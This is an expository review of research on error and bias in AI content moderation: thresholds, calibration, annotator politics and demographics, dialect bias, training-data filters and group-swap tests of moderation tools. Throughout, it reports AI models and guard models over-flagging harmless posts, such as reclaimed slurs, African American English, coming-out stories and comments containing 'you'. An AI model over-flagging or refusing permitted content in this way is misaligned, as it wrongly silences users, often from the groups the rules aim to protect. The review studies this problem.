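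In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent five million queries to five commercial moderation services and found that the services often relied on words for groups, such as "black", to predict hate speech. The services flagged too many posts that argued against hate, used reclaimed slurs or concerned Black, LGBTQIA+, Jewish or Muslim people. They also missed hate expressed in coded language, especially against LGBTQIA+ people. A lower threshold for flagging would catch more coded hate but also remove more of these groups' posts about themselves. The most extreme result comes from Chance and Chang's test of reclaimed slurs, in which the guard model WildGuard flagged every reclaimed use.

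The extra false alarms can have an unintended ideological effect. Suppose people who write bluntly about racism mostly vote one way, and people who quote scripture against homosexuality mostly vote the other. A lower threshold will remove more permitted posts from whichever group's vocabulary is closer to what the classifier learned to treat as hateful. An auditor who reads the rules will find nothing wrong, because the policy is neutral and the threshold is the same for everyone, but the error rates may still fail some tests of fairness between groups.

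### Safety-Flag

Even without an instruction about safety, models also differ in which mistake they tend to make. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) measured this with about 200 items from each of seven existing test sets, roughly half harmful and half harmless. The items include chatbot prompts, descriptions of immoral acts, statements about minorities, and harmless questions written to sound dangerous. Each general-purpose model received the same instruction, chose between "flag" and "do not flag", and gave its confidence. The table shows some of the results.

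| Model | Harmless items flagged | Harmful items missed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 85% | 8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 27% | 8% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 19% | 9% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 10% | 54% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 10% | 19% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6% | 25% |

The two extremes, Llama and OLMo, are small, older open models that a large platform would be unlikely to choose today. The two GPT models, which Hu added for reference, miss harmful items more often than they flag harmless ones. Gemma and GPT-4.1 mini are nearly equally accurate overall, at 83% and 85%, but Gemma's mistakes are mostly false alarms and GPT-4.1 mini's are mostly misses.

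Llama flagged one of the harmless items, which describes coming out to one's parents as hard but freeing. OLMo passed a statement that contains no slur but says disabled children should not be allowed in public schools.

Some of this comes from the format of the question. "Flag" was option A, and when Hu swapped the letters, Llama's false alarms on the harmless but dangerous-sounding questions fell from 97% to 33%, while OLMo's false alarms on the descriptions of immoral acts rose from 3% to 73%. Rewording the instruction had less effect, and the direction of a model's errors stayed the same in 11 of 12 comparisons.

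Hu also tested four guard models on six of the test sets. On average, the guard models raised fewer false alarms than the general models, but ShieldGemma missed half the harmful items and Llama Guard 3 missed about a third. Many of ShieldGemma's misses reflect its short list of harms rather than a high threshold for flagging.

Hu scored each model by its error rates, weighted by the prevalence of harmful content and by how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. Among the six main models, OLMo had the best score when no more than 5% of content was harmful, even though it misses more than half of that content. When a miss counted as ten times as bad as a false alarm, models that miss less did better. The false-alarm rates would probably be lower on a real platform, where most harmless posts don't look dangerous.

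### Calibration

The cost-based rule works only if the model is calibrated, meaning that its scores match the actual rate of violations. For example, about 10% of the posts it scores at 0.1 should break the policy. All six of Hu's main models were overconfident, with an average gap between confidence and accuracy that ranged from 13 percentage points for OLMo to 37 for Llama. OLMo was the best calibrated of the six but still a poor moderator.

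Hu corrected the scores with a standard method called temperature scaling, which converts a probability p to log-odds (the logarithm of p/(1 − p)), divides by a number T, and converts the result back. T comes from labelled examples. For Mistral 7B it was 5.7, which turns a score of 0.99 into 0.69 and 0.01 into 0.31. Across the six models, the method reduced calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.

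The correction leaves a score of 0.5 unchanged, so it changes no verdicts at a threshold of 0.5, but it can change many at a threshold of 0.1. There, a post with a raw score of 0.01 would stay up, but its corrected score of 0.31 would get it flagged. A platform that applies a threshold of 0.1 to overconfident raw scores is therefore not treating a miss as nine times as bad as a false alarm, even if its staff believe it is.

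Prevalence also affects the score. Half of Hu's items were harmful, so a score calibrated on them is too high for a feed where 2.7% of posts are harmful. Elkan gives a correction for this, which assumes that harmful posts look the same in both places and that harmless posts do too. It lowers the score of 0.69 to about 0.06, which is below the 0.1 threshold, so whether the post is flagged could depend on whether anyone applied the correction.

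Newer models also vary. *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (Yadav, 2026) compared 14 recent models on comments that human raters had judged for toxicity. The average gap between the model and the raters was 5 points for GPT-5.6 Sol and 19 for Claude Haiku 4.5, though the test had only 56 comments. Yadav also tested a cheap commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text, on a much larger sample. When it gave a comment a 97% chance of being toxic, only 49% of raters on average agreed.

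### When the instruction is in words

Under policy-as-prompt, there may be no numerical threshold to set. Given the instruction "put safety first", the model has to weigh wrongful removals against missed harm itself. Researchers have tested this ability mainly outside moderation, and with the penalty for each kind of error stated, which should make the task easier.

In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) gave six small models a description of a case and told them how bad each possible mistake would be, then asked for a probability and a decision. When the models answered without reasoning first, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted their own stated probabilities. Reasoning reduced this to 5–8% for three of the larger models.

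In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) used models' medical decisions to infer how heavily the models weighed each kind of error. When the prompt specified the weights, the models usually adjusted their decisions in the right direction, but often by too little or too much. GPT-5 moved in the wrong direction in 12.5% of settings with high reasoning effort and 25% with minimal effort. The models also described their own priorities poorly, typically claiming to weigh misses more heavily than their decisions implied, so asking a model how strict it is being is not a reliable check.

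Older open models did even worse. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested four of them by telling them that missing a case of diabetes was up to 20 times as bad as a false alarm, or the reverse. The models responded correctly to increases in the stated severity of each mistake in only 2 of 12 combinations of model and phrasing.

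A sentence in a moderation prompt can act like a change of threshold. Chance and Chang added a statement to ShieldGemma's hate speech policy that reclaimed language is not a violation. The average score fell by 0.13 for reclaimed slurs, but also by 0.06 for hateful ones. F1 rose from 0.45 to 0.64 because the model had been flagging too much, not because it got better at telling the two uses apart. "Put safety first" may have the opposite effect, raising the scores of harmful and harmless posts together.

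### Sending uncertain posts to people

A platform can also ask a person to decide. Yadav's main example assigns a loss of 5 to a miss, 1 to a false alarm and 0.5 to a human review. If p is the probability that a post is harmful, leaving it up has an expected loss of 5p, removing it has an expected loss of 1 − p, and review always has a loss of 0.5. The expected loss is lowest if the platform leaves posts up when p is below 0.1, reviews them when p is between 0.1 and 0.5, and removes the rest automatically.

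Hu tested a simpler version, in which people review the half of items a model is least confident about. The error rate on the remaining half fell from 13.6% to 4.4% for Qwen 2.5 32B, and from 17.3% to 8.4% for Gemma. It fell only from 32.2% to 24.7% for OLMo, which is often confident when it is wrong. These figures don't include the reviewers' own mistakes, and few platforms could pay people to read half of all posts. Temperature scaling doesn't help choose which posts to review, because it doesn't change how they rank by confidence.

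Having people review the posts a model is uncertain about may not catch the ones people disagree on. Yadav's data came from a collection of online comments that records what share of raters called each one toxic. The cheap model gave the comment "Thank you for clearly demonstrating your lack of a functioning brain" a 96% chance of being toxic, but only 59% of raters called it toxic. Across more than 140,000 comments, the model's uncertainty was no better than chance at identifying the ones that divided raters most.

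Yadav's partial remedy was to ask the model six narrower questions, such as whether the comment is a threat or an insult, and measure how uncertain its answers were. This scored 0.75 at finding the most disputed comments, where 0.5 is chance, but only 0.52 on a second dataset, about hate speech.

Even a calibrated model would leave some closely disputed posts unreviewed under Yadav's penalties. If p is the share of people who think a post breaks the rules, a post with p = 0.55 is removed automatically, although 45% of people would allow it. Satire and heated political argument can therefore be removed without a person reading them, while reviewers spend their time on posts that most people would allow. The upper limit of 0.5 comes from setting the penalty for a review at half the penalty for a false alarm. The penalty for a miss affects only the lower limit.

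### Where a low threshold is justified

Liu and colleagues argue for low thresholds in medicine, where even a small probability of disease can count as high risk if missing it would be terrible. Low thresholds also make sense for some moderation. If a post announces a shooting at a named school tomorrow, someone should read it even if there is only a 5% chance that it is serious. The harm would be grave and irreversible, a warning might prevent it, and a false alarm takes up a few minutes of a reviewer's time. Bomb-making instructions also justify a low threshold, because a single copy can be enough to do the damage.

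The argument is weaker for insults, offensive opinions and disputed claims of fact. One missed insult rarely does serious damage. Someone who accepts Waldron's view that harm to a group's standing builds up over many posts can reasonably give misses more weight. But wrongful removals also build up, and they may fall on the same group. For misinformation, a threshold of 0.1 means removing even claims to which the system assigns a 90% chance of being permitted. That is hard to defend when the claim is part of a political argument and other users could answer it.

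The right threshold also depends on what the platform does after a flag. Suicide is as grave as any harm, but deleting a post from someone who is asking for help could cut them off from the people who would have replied. Showing that person a helpline number does almost no harm. A platform could therefore use a very low threshold for offering help and a high one for deletion. The cost-based rule allows this because each case can have its own threshold when the costs differ, as *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) points out.

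Changing the threshold on a single "unsafe" score is a poor substitute, because the score may measure how sure the model is rather than how serious the harm would be. *FlexGuard* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) graded 4,000 chatbot prompts and exchanges by severity and tested models under strict, moderate and loose definitions of harm. On prompts, Qwen3Guard's F1 was 19.2% lower under the loose definition than under the strict one, even with a new threshold chosen for each, so a high threshold had not reliably picked out the most serious cases.

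A low threshold for every category can make people less safe if reviewers have to check each flag. In the million-post example, they have to read 27,820 posts under the ordinary setting and 72,950 under the safety-first setting. Unless the platform has them review threats to life first, the post about the school may wait behind thousands of insults and false alarms.

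## Whose judgments the training labels record

A classifier's scores come from labelled examples, so a slant in the labels stays in the system wherever the platform puts the threshold.

### From guideline to label

To label comments for a toxicity classifier, a platform usually shows each one to a few annotators, who vote on whether it fits the guideline. The classifier then normally learns from one label per comment, usually the majority's, although some methods keep the individual votes. A company can also train a classifier on its reviewers' past decisions, as Meta does, in which case the reviewers are the annotators.

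Civil Comments is a large public collection of comments from news sites, rated by crowd workers. In *"You" Is Not Toxic*, Yue and Vance (2026) count a comment as toxic if at least half its raters called it toxic or very toxic. Most of the comments had four raters, so two people could decide the label. The raters saw each comment alone, without the one it replied to.

People in one group might call a certain post toxic 70% of the time, and people in another group 30% of the time. If the second group supplies 80% of the annotators, the expected share of toxic votes is 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 70% = 38%, and the majority label is "not toxic". If the first group supplies 80%, the share is 62% and the label is "toxic". Both systems have the same policy, so an auditor who read only the policy would find no difference between them.

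With only five annotators per post, chance also affects the label. The pool dominated by the lenient group would label the post toxic about 28% of the time, and the pool dominated by the strict group about 72%. A well-calibrated classifier trained on thousands of similar posts would score them near 0.28 or 0.72, depending on which pool labeled them. At a threshold of 0.5, the platform would leave up all of these posts if the mostly lenient pool had labeled the training data and remove all of them if the mostly strict pool had, even though a large minority of annotators disagreed in either case.

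### The dialect studies

The best-known evidence that labels are skewed concerns African American English (AAE), a set of varieties of English used by many Black Americans and some other people. AAE speakers casually use some words that outsiders hear as insults. In 2019, Google's toxicity scorer Perspective gave "I saw him yesterday" a score of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" a score of 95%. The example comes from *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019), which examined two collections of tweets labelled by crowd workers, one of about 25,000 and one of about 100,000.

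The researchers estimated each tweet's dialect from its words. The more a tweet resembled AAE, the more likely it was to be labelled "offensive" in the first collection (a correlation of 0.42) or "abusive" in the second (0.35). They then trained a classifier on each collection and tested it on tweets it hadn't seen. Among tweets that annotators had not labelled offensive, the first classifier wrongly labelled 46.3% of those in AAE offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in white-aligned English. For the second classifier, the equivalent figures for "abusive" were 26.0% and 4.5%. The classifiers thus flagged AAE tweets that the annotators had not, presumably because casual AAE words were so common in the tweets that did have an offensive label.

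The second classifier made the opposite mistake more often with white-aligned English. It treated as harmless 30.5% of the white-aligned tweets that annotators had labelled abusive, hateful or spam, compared with 4.2% of such tweets in African American English (AAE).

Sap and colleagues also tested whether context would change the labels. Five crowd workers judged each of 1,351 tweets, and the question stayed the same while the background information varied. With no added information, workers said that tweets in African American English could offend someone in 42.5% of their judgments. The share fell to 33.1% when the instructions gave the tweet's likely dialect, and to 30.1% when they asked workers to consider the author's likely race. The researchers acknowledge that some workers may have changed their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced.

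In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) studied five collections of tweets, one of which Davidson had helped build. They trained a simple classifier on each collection and ran the classifiers on samples from 1.1 million tweets by people who mostly wrote in AAE and 14.5 million by people who mostly wrote in white-aligned English. The table shows how often the classifiers assigned some of the labels.

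| Who labelled the training tweets | Label | AAE | White-aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers (Davidson's collection) | Hate speech | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Crowd workers (Davidson's collection) | Offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% |
| Crowd workers (largest collection) | Abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% |
| Researchers | Harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% |
| Feminist and anti-racism activists | Sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% |
| Researchers, with outside review | Racism | 0.1% | 0.3% |

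The gap remained even when activists chosen for their commitment to fighting racism labeled the training data. The classifier trained on their labels marked tweets in African American English as sexist almost twice as often as the comparison tweets.

These flag rates may differ, though, because the two sets of tweets contain different amounts of abuse. To reduce this problem, Davidson and colleagues compared only tweets containing the same word. Most gaps shrank and a few reversed. Among tweets with a spelling of the n-word that many Black speakers use casually, the classifier trained on Davidson's collection labeled 57.8% of the AAE tweets and 64.5% of the white-aligned ones as hate speech. The researchers concede they can't rule out real differences between the two sets. Sap and colleagues' false-alarm rates are better evidence of unequal treatment because they compare tweets with the same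 label.

Later work has confirmed the basic finding but complicated the explanation. *Examining Racial Bias in an Online Abuse Corpus with Structural Topic Modeling* (Davidson and Bhattacharya, 2020) found that some topics in the largest collection were strongly associated with African American English (AAE) and often labelled abusive, so part of the gap may come from what people discuss. *How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) reported that a widely used open toxicity model still scored AAE text as 1.8 times as toxic as standard English on average, though the study was small and had only one author.

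*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, a review by Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), describes an earlier test in which four moderation models judged harmless uses of reclaimed slurs. The models got only about 18% to 40% of these uses right but handled harmless swearing almost perfectly. Sabadin and colleagues suggest that the training data contained plenty of friendly swearing and very few friendly slurs.

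### Annotators' political and racial attitudes

*Annotators with Attitudes*, by Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), tested whether the dialect gap arose because white annotators misjudged Black speech, and found something different. In one study, 641 Americans rated the same 15 posts. In another, 173 people rated 571 posts, and six people from different racial and political groups judged each post. Participants also answered questions about their politics and beliefs.

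In the first study, Black and white participants did not differ detectably in how offensive they found the AAE posts. Politics had a modest effect, mainly in the second study, where conservatives rated AAE posts as somewhat more offensive and more racist than liberals did. Conservatism also correlated with rating ordinary swearing as more offensive (r = 0.17).

For anti-Black posts, the effect was much larger and went the other way. More conservative participants rated these posts as less racist (correlation −0.44). Ratings also fell with higher scores on a scale of racist beliefs (−0.57) and rose with the belief that hate speech does serious harm (+0.53). A mostly conservative pool would therefore tend to flag more swearing and more AAE but fewer anti-Black posts, so neither side's annotators are stricter about every kind of post.

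The categories are open to dispute. The five anti-Black posts in the first study included "Where is white history month?" and "I don't get government benefits just for being white". Some people would call these racist and others would call them political complaints, and the researchers had to choose a label before they could measure anything. The scale used to measure racist beliefs also includes denying that racial inequality exists, so it partly measures political opinion. Annotators' attitudes predict their labels, but that correlation doesn't establish whose labels are correct.

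Sap and colleagues also note that some makers of hate speech datasets deliberately chose annotators with liberal views. That might produce more consistent labels, but it would also build one side's judgment into the classifier. In their small check on Perspective, its scores for anti-Black posts correlated slightly more with the ratings of people with high racist-belief scores (0.29) than with those of people with low scores (0.17), a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance.

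The direction of the relationship between annotators' politics and their labels also depends on what they are reading. In *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), a study of posts about US elections, annotators further to the right were more likely to label posts "hate speech", although the correlation was weak, at about 0.14.

### Who asks for removal

In *Whose Judgments Count?*, Chen and Lee (2026) distinguished between calling a comment toxic and wanting it removed. They used data on 16,221 Americans who had rated 102,463 comments from Twitter, Reddit and the forum 4chan. About five people judged each comment. They rated its toxicity from 0 to 4, then said whether the platform should allow it, remove it or decide by context.

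Chen and Lee compared people who had judged the same comment, leaving out comments on which everyone made the same choice. Women asked for removal 33% of the time and men 30%. Asian respondents did so 39% of the time, Black respondents 35% and Hispanic respondents 33%, all more often than white respondents. Across all comments, including those with unanimous judgments, people asked for removal 15% of the time.

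The table gives differences calculated from their regression results. An odds ratio of 1.19 means the first group's odds of asking for removal are 19% higher than the second group's. Each comparison controls for the respondents' other traits, and the last column also controls for how toxic they found the comment.

| Comparison | Difference in toxicity rating | Odds ratio for removal | Odds ratio at equal toxicity rating |
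|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | −0.03 | 1.19 | 1.33 |
| Asian and white | −0.02 | 1.34 | 1.66 |
| Black and white | +0.30 | 1.59 | 1.11 |
| Lesbian, gay or bisexual (LGB) and other | +0.28 | 1.10 | 0.72 |
| Liberal and conservative | −0.21 | 0.75 | 0.97 |

Women and Asian respondents saw slightly less toxicity than men and white respondents but asked for removal more often, so perceived toxicity can't explain their additional requests. LGB respondents saw more toxicity but were less likely than others to ask for a comment's removal when they rated it equally toxic. Black respondents' higher toxicity ratings explain most of the difference in how often they asked for removal.

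Conservatives asked for more removal than liberals, contrary to the common assumption that the left wants more content taken down. Almost all of the difference disappears after accounting for conservatives' higher toxicity ratings. The earlier finding about swearing may help explain the result, since comments from sites like 4chan are often crude. A sample of posts about race might give the opposite result.

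Chen and Lee then simulated moderation by drawing teams of 20 from the respondents and letting one randomly chosen team member decide whether to remove each comment. They measured how much lower each group's average toxicity rating was for the comments that remained. As the share of men on the team rose from 10% to 90%, the reduction for women fell from 22.5% to 12%. Black respondents had the smallest reduction of any racial group, between 10.6% and 13.5%, on each of four teams modelled on real populations, including the US population.

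A majority vote of five did not solve this. Black respondents still got less reduction than white respondents until they made up about 60% of the pool, and LGB respondents got less than others until they reached about 70%. These votes relied on estimates of how people would have judged comments they had never seen.

The simulation counts a removal as a benefit to everyone who disliked the comment and ignores any loss to its author or to readers who valued it. It therefore shows whose standards a pool enforces, not whether more removal would be better. Chen and Lee didn't vary the pool's politics, but their regression suggests that a more conservative pool would remove more of these particular comments.

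### Is the disagreement just noise?

A sceptic could object that annotators disagree a great deal whoever they are. In Chen and Lee's data, agreement was just 0.14 on a scale where 1 means everyone agrees and 0 means agreement is no better than chance. The average gap between women and men was three percentage points, so two women picked at random would often disagree too. On this view, the labels are mostly noisy, and the solution is to hire more annotators for each post.

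Adding annotators reduces random error. In the invented example, a panel of 101 people from the pool dominated by the lenient group would label the post toxic less than 1% of the time, compared with 28% for a panel of five. But the larger panel's labels would still reflect the lenient group's standard, and would do so more reliably. To change the standard, the platform would have to change who is in the pool or how it counts their votes.

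Some of the disagreement is also predictable. Chen and Lee trained one model to predict removal decisions from the comment alone and another to predict them from the comment and information about the person judging it. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the first scored 0.74 and the second 0.84. The second model learned individual habits as well as group differences, so the improvement doesn't measure the effect of group membership alone.

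Most disagreement between any two annotators is probably personal, as the sceptic says, but personal quirks tend to cancel out in a large pool, while differences between groups do not. A three-point gap between groups changes the majority label only when opinion is already almost evenly split, but the 40-point gap in the example could change it for many posts. Large gaps are more likely on posts about race, where ratings vary strongly with politics, than on the average comment.

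### Language models as annotators

Perspective closes at the end of 2026, and researchers increasingly use language models to label text. These models belong to no demographic group, but their errors can still follow a pattern. Yue and Vance compared models with crowd raters on 1.25 million Civil Comments posts and found that the models treated the word "you" as a sign of toxicity. Among comments the crowd considered harmless, Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged 12% of those without the word and 51% of those with four or more second-person words. A single human rater flagged 6% and 10%, respectively. Haiku labeled "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you".

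All seven models Yue and Vance tested were more likely to wrongly flag a harmless comment if it contained a second-person word. This bias affects conversations more than standalone statements, because 61% of the harmless comments six or more replies down a thread contained such a word, compared with 23% of those that opened one. People who argue directly with each other would therefore get more false alarms, whatever their politics. Yue and Vance didn't compare political camps.

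A model's overall agreement with human labels may not reveal such a pattern. On a smaller sample, Haiku's toxicity ratings agreed with the crowd's better than Gemma's did. But toxicity appeared to rise in deeper replies when rated by Haiku, and to fall slightly when rated by Gemma or the crowd.

### Filters that remove text before training

Labels can also influence a general language model before anyone asks it to moderate. Developers filter abuse and pornography out of the web pages they use for training. Some use lists of banned words, and others use classifiers. Dolma, an open collection of training text, was filtered with a classifier trained on toxicity labels. Annotators may thus have helped decide which text a language model was trained on without ever having heard of the model.

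In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) audited four such filters and three guard models on sentences from the web that mention people's gender or region of origin. The table shows the share of sentences that some of these systems flagged.

| System | Cisgender | Transgender | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of sexual words | 48.5% | 76.8% | 47.3% | 61.4% |
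| Dolma's classifier | 23.0% | 20.5% | 23.5% | 25.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 21.5% | 38.1% | 19.4% | 30.1% |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.6% | 68.3% | 42.1% | 56.5% |

The word list and the guard models flagged mentions of transgender people and women more often. Dolma's classifier, the one trained on annotators' labels, flagged mentions of each group at nearly the same rate. The rates are high because they cover only sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged, and they don't account for the sentences' content. If more of the sentences about women came from pornographic advertising, even a perfect filter would flag them more often.

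Two linguistics students read 500 of the sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those the filters flagged and 91.3% of those the guard models flagged. These figures reflect only two readers, and Stranisci and colleagues had deliberately picked many sentences on which the systems disagreed. The students would have kept some political opinions, including one that accused the Democratic Party of using asylum to bring in foreigners as part of a voter drive. All three guard models flagged that sentence, but none of the filters did.

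*Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites research showing that quality and toxicity filters remove a disproportionate amount of African American English, which makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of documents in major training collections. A model trained on the remaining text would have few examples of the dialect in ordinary use, so it might be more likely to misread it as hostile. The audit by Stranisci and colleagues doesn't test whether filtering has this effect, because it didn't compare how models trained on filtered and unfiltered text classify the dialect.

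### User reports as labels

User reports can also serve as labels, in which case the annotators are the users who choose to report. Suppose 60% of a platform's users belong to one political camp and 40% to the other, and that readers report 2% of the opposing camp's posts and 1% of their own camp's. For every 1,000 readers, a post from the minority camp gets 16 reports and a post from the majority camp gets 14. If the split is 80 to 20, the figures are 18 and 12. Both camps behave identically, but a classifier trained on the reports would learn to rate the minority's posts as worse.

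*Spiral of Silence* (Bao and Liu, 2025) warns that users may report posts as toxic because they dislike the opinion. Its mathematical model doesn't include reports, but it shows how readers' reactions can silence a minority even under a neutral moderation rule. Each user belongs to a majority or minority camp and is permanently either toxic or civil. Readers dislike toxic posts and posts from the other camp, and a number α between 0 and 1 sets how much weight they give to the camp. Users post more when they expect likes and less when they expect dislikes. The platform removes the same share of toxic posts from both camps, and the remaining posts reach more readers because they have less competition.

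If users split 60 to 40 and a dislike hurts as much as a like pleases, the expected reaction from each reader is 0.25 − 0.4α for a civil member of the majority and 0.25 − 0.6α for a civil member of the minority. When α is 0.5, these are +0.05 and −0.05. Removing toxic posts gives both people a larger audience, which then encourages the majority member and discourages the minority member. Moderation encourages civil users in both camps if α is below about 0.42 and discourages both if α is above about 0.63.

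The result depends on the assumption that a larger audience brings proportionally more hostility. When Bao and Liu let the platform show posts mainly to people in the author's own camp, minority users faced less hostility but also reached fewer readers, and their civil posts could become more or less common. Toxic posts from the minority could also increase if moderation was weak. Where civil minority users fall silent, a classifier trained on the platform's posts will have fewer harmless examples of that camp's writing.

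## Political leanings in the models that moderate

Language models learn from far more text than annotators could label, and much of it is political argument. If one side wrote more of that argument, a model may have picked up that side's idea of what counts as hateful.

In an early study, *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (2023), Feng, Park and colleagues traced political leanings from training text into detectors of hate speech and misinformation, and found that the detectors treated identity groups unequally. They could also change a model's politics by training it on more text. Their models are several generations old, but later researchers have looked more closely at what the training text contains and at how newer models handle political posts.

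### Left and right in the training text

Developers usually train a model in two stages. Pre-training uses raw text, mostly web pages. Post-training turns the model into an assistant, using example conversations and pairs of answers with the better one marked. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) examined training text for three open model families, OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia. They sampled about 1.4 million documents and used two language models to classify them as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral, a category that included everything without political content.

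| Collection | Used for | Left | Right | Left documents per right document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile | Pre-training Pythia | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Dolma 3 | Pre-training OLMo 3 | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| RefinedWeb | Pre-training Falcon 2 | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| Dolmino 3 | Late pre-training of OLMo 3 | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| Example conversations | Post-training OLMo 3 | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
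| Answer pairs | Post-training OLMo 3 | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

Left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones in every collection. The margin is widest in the post-training data, where fewer than 3% of documents are political. The two models that sorted the documents made mistakes, possibly in both directions. In a set of news articles graded by human experts, they identified 75% of the right-leaning articles but only 59% of the left-leaning ones, so they may have undercounted left-leaning documents. But their instructions also listed "estate tax" as a left-leaning term and "death tax" as a right-leaning one. "Estate tax" is the tax's legal name, so the models could have counted a neutral guide to inheritance as left-leaning.

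As a second check, Ceron and colleagues counted documents from 94 of the most visited American news outlets. They classed an outlet as left-leaning if more of its graded articles leaned left than right, which gave 74 left-leaning outlets and 20 right-leaning ones. Documents from the left-leaning outlets made up 1.09% of Dolma 3 and those from the right-leaning outlets 0.20%, so about 85% of the matched documents came from the left-leaning group. But 79% of the outlets were left-leaning, so taking the same number of articles from every outlet would have produced nearly the same imbalance. The check also covered only documents that the two language models had already sorted as left or right, so it isn't fully independent of the first count.

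Ceron and colleagues then compared the data with the models' opinions on eight policy issues. They scored the data on each issue as (S − O)/(S + O), where S is the number of documents in support and O is the number opposed. Scores run from −1 (all opposed) to 1 (all in support). In RefinedWeb, 839 documents supported stronger environmental protection and 217 opposed it, a score of 0.59, while 234 supported restricting migration and 280 opposed it, a score of −0.09. They measured the models' opinions with 239 statements from European voting-advice websites, each in 72 versions. Across the pairs of model and dataset, the average correlation between the data's scores and the models' scores was 0.88. However, each correlation rests on only eight issues, and the one for Pythia (0.66) wasn't statistically significant. They stress that they haven't shown that changing the data would change the opinions.

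A model's political leanings may not carry over to its moderation decisions. A model whose answers favour free childcare won't necessarily be biased when classifying "Progressives are poisoning our schools" as hateful or not. Left-leaning training text might teach a model to recognise contempt for minorities, but it might also contain so much contempt for conservatives that the model classifies such contempt as ordinary argument. Counting documents by political leaning can't show whether either happens, or whether post-training corrects it.

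Some evidence suggests that a partisan effect on verdicts is possible. In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) used 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress to search for party affiliation in the internal activity of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. One direction in that activity separated Republican from Democratic tweets with a score of 0.945, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Strengthening or removing that direction while the model was writing changed its output. Tam studied writing, not moderation, but a model that represents party this clearly could also use that information when it judges a post.

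### Changing only the target

The most direct test of a moderation model's verdicts is to swap the group that a hostile sentence attacks. In early 2023, the data scientist David Rozado ran this test on OpenAI's moderation tool for developers. He reported that it flagged the same insults more readily when they were about women than about men, and about liberals than about conservatives.

The broad view of harm might justify the gap between women and men, but it hardly justifies the one between liberals and conservatives. A better objection is that bare insults of this kind are a poor sample of what people post, so the gap could be quite different in size on a real platform. OpenAI has also replaced the tool.

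Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, used the same method on a much larger scale and included OpenAI's newer tool. Each test sentence began with "all" or "some", named one of 125 groups and added one of about 55 hateful phrases. Most sentences then urged readers to do something about the group, in mild, strong or very specific terms. Every group had the same 7,668 sentences apart from its name, for a total of 958,500.

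They ran the sentences through seven systems. Three were built for moderation: OpenAI's tool, a similar one from the French company Mistral, and Google's Perspective. The other four were general models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Mistral Large. Each system returned a score from 0 to 1. Average scores across all groups ranged from 0.51 for Perspective to 0.94 for Mistral's moderation tool. The table shows six systems' average scores for two of the groups.

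| System | "Woke people" | Christians |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral's moderation tool | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| Perspective | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 0.42 | 0.81 |

OpenAI's tool has the lowest score in the first column and the second highest in the second, so the systems differ in more than how strict they are. Fasching and Lelkes estimated that the tool flags anything scoring above about 0.40, so it probably let through many hateful sentences about "woke people" while flagging most of those about Christians. Switching from DeepSeek V3 to this tool would change how well a platform protected one group relative to the other.

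The two groups aren't a matched political pair, so this result differs from the bias Rozado described and doesn't refute his finding. Christians are a religious group, and most hate speech rules protect religion but not political opinion. The averages across the seven systems fit that explanation. Hateful sentences scored 0.82 when they targeted sexual orientation, 0.79 for race, 0.74 for religion and 0.56 for ideology. Fasching and Lelkes deliberately gave the general models no definition of hate speech, so these models used their own. A platform that wants to protect political groups should expect weaker enforcement unless its policy explicitly covers them.

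The general models also applied different hate speech thresholds to different groups, which Fasching and Lelkes found by comparing each model's scores with its yes-or-no verdicts. Mistral Large started to answer "hate speech" at a score of around 0.4 for Christians and "woke people", around 0.5 for Asians and above 0.6 for some slurs against Black people. Its figures call for caution, though, because it often refused to score sentences with slurs. OpenAI's and Mistral's moderation tools each used one threshold for everyone, but they still scored the same words differently depending on the group.

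A second set of sentences was friendly or neutral toward the same groups. Mistral's moderation tool scored praise for Ku Klux Klan members above 0.99, while OpenAI's scored it 0.03. For praise of "alt-right members", Mistral's tool averaged 0.957 and GPT-4o averaged zero. Mistral's tool seems to have reacted to the group's name and OpenAI's to the sentence's tone. Friendly sentences about "commies" averaged below 0.035 across the systems, so Mistral's tool can't have averaged more than about 0.25 on them. That difference will seem reasonable to someone who regards the alt-right as a racist movement, but slanted to someone who regards it and communism as comparable extremes. Either way, the high score is a false alarm under a rule against attacking people, because such a rule doesn't forbid praising them.

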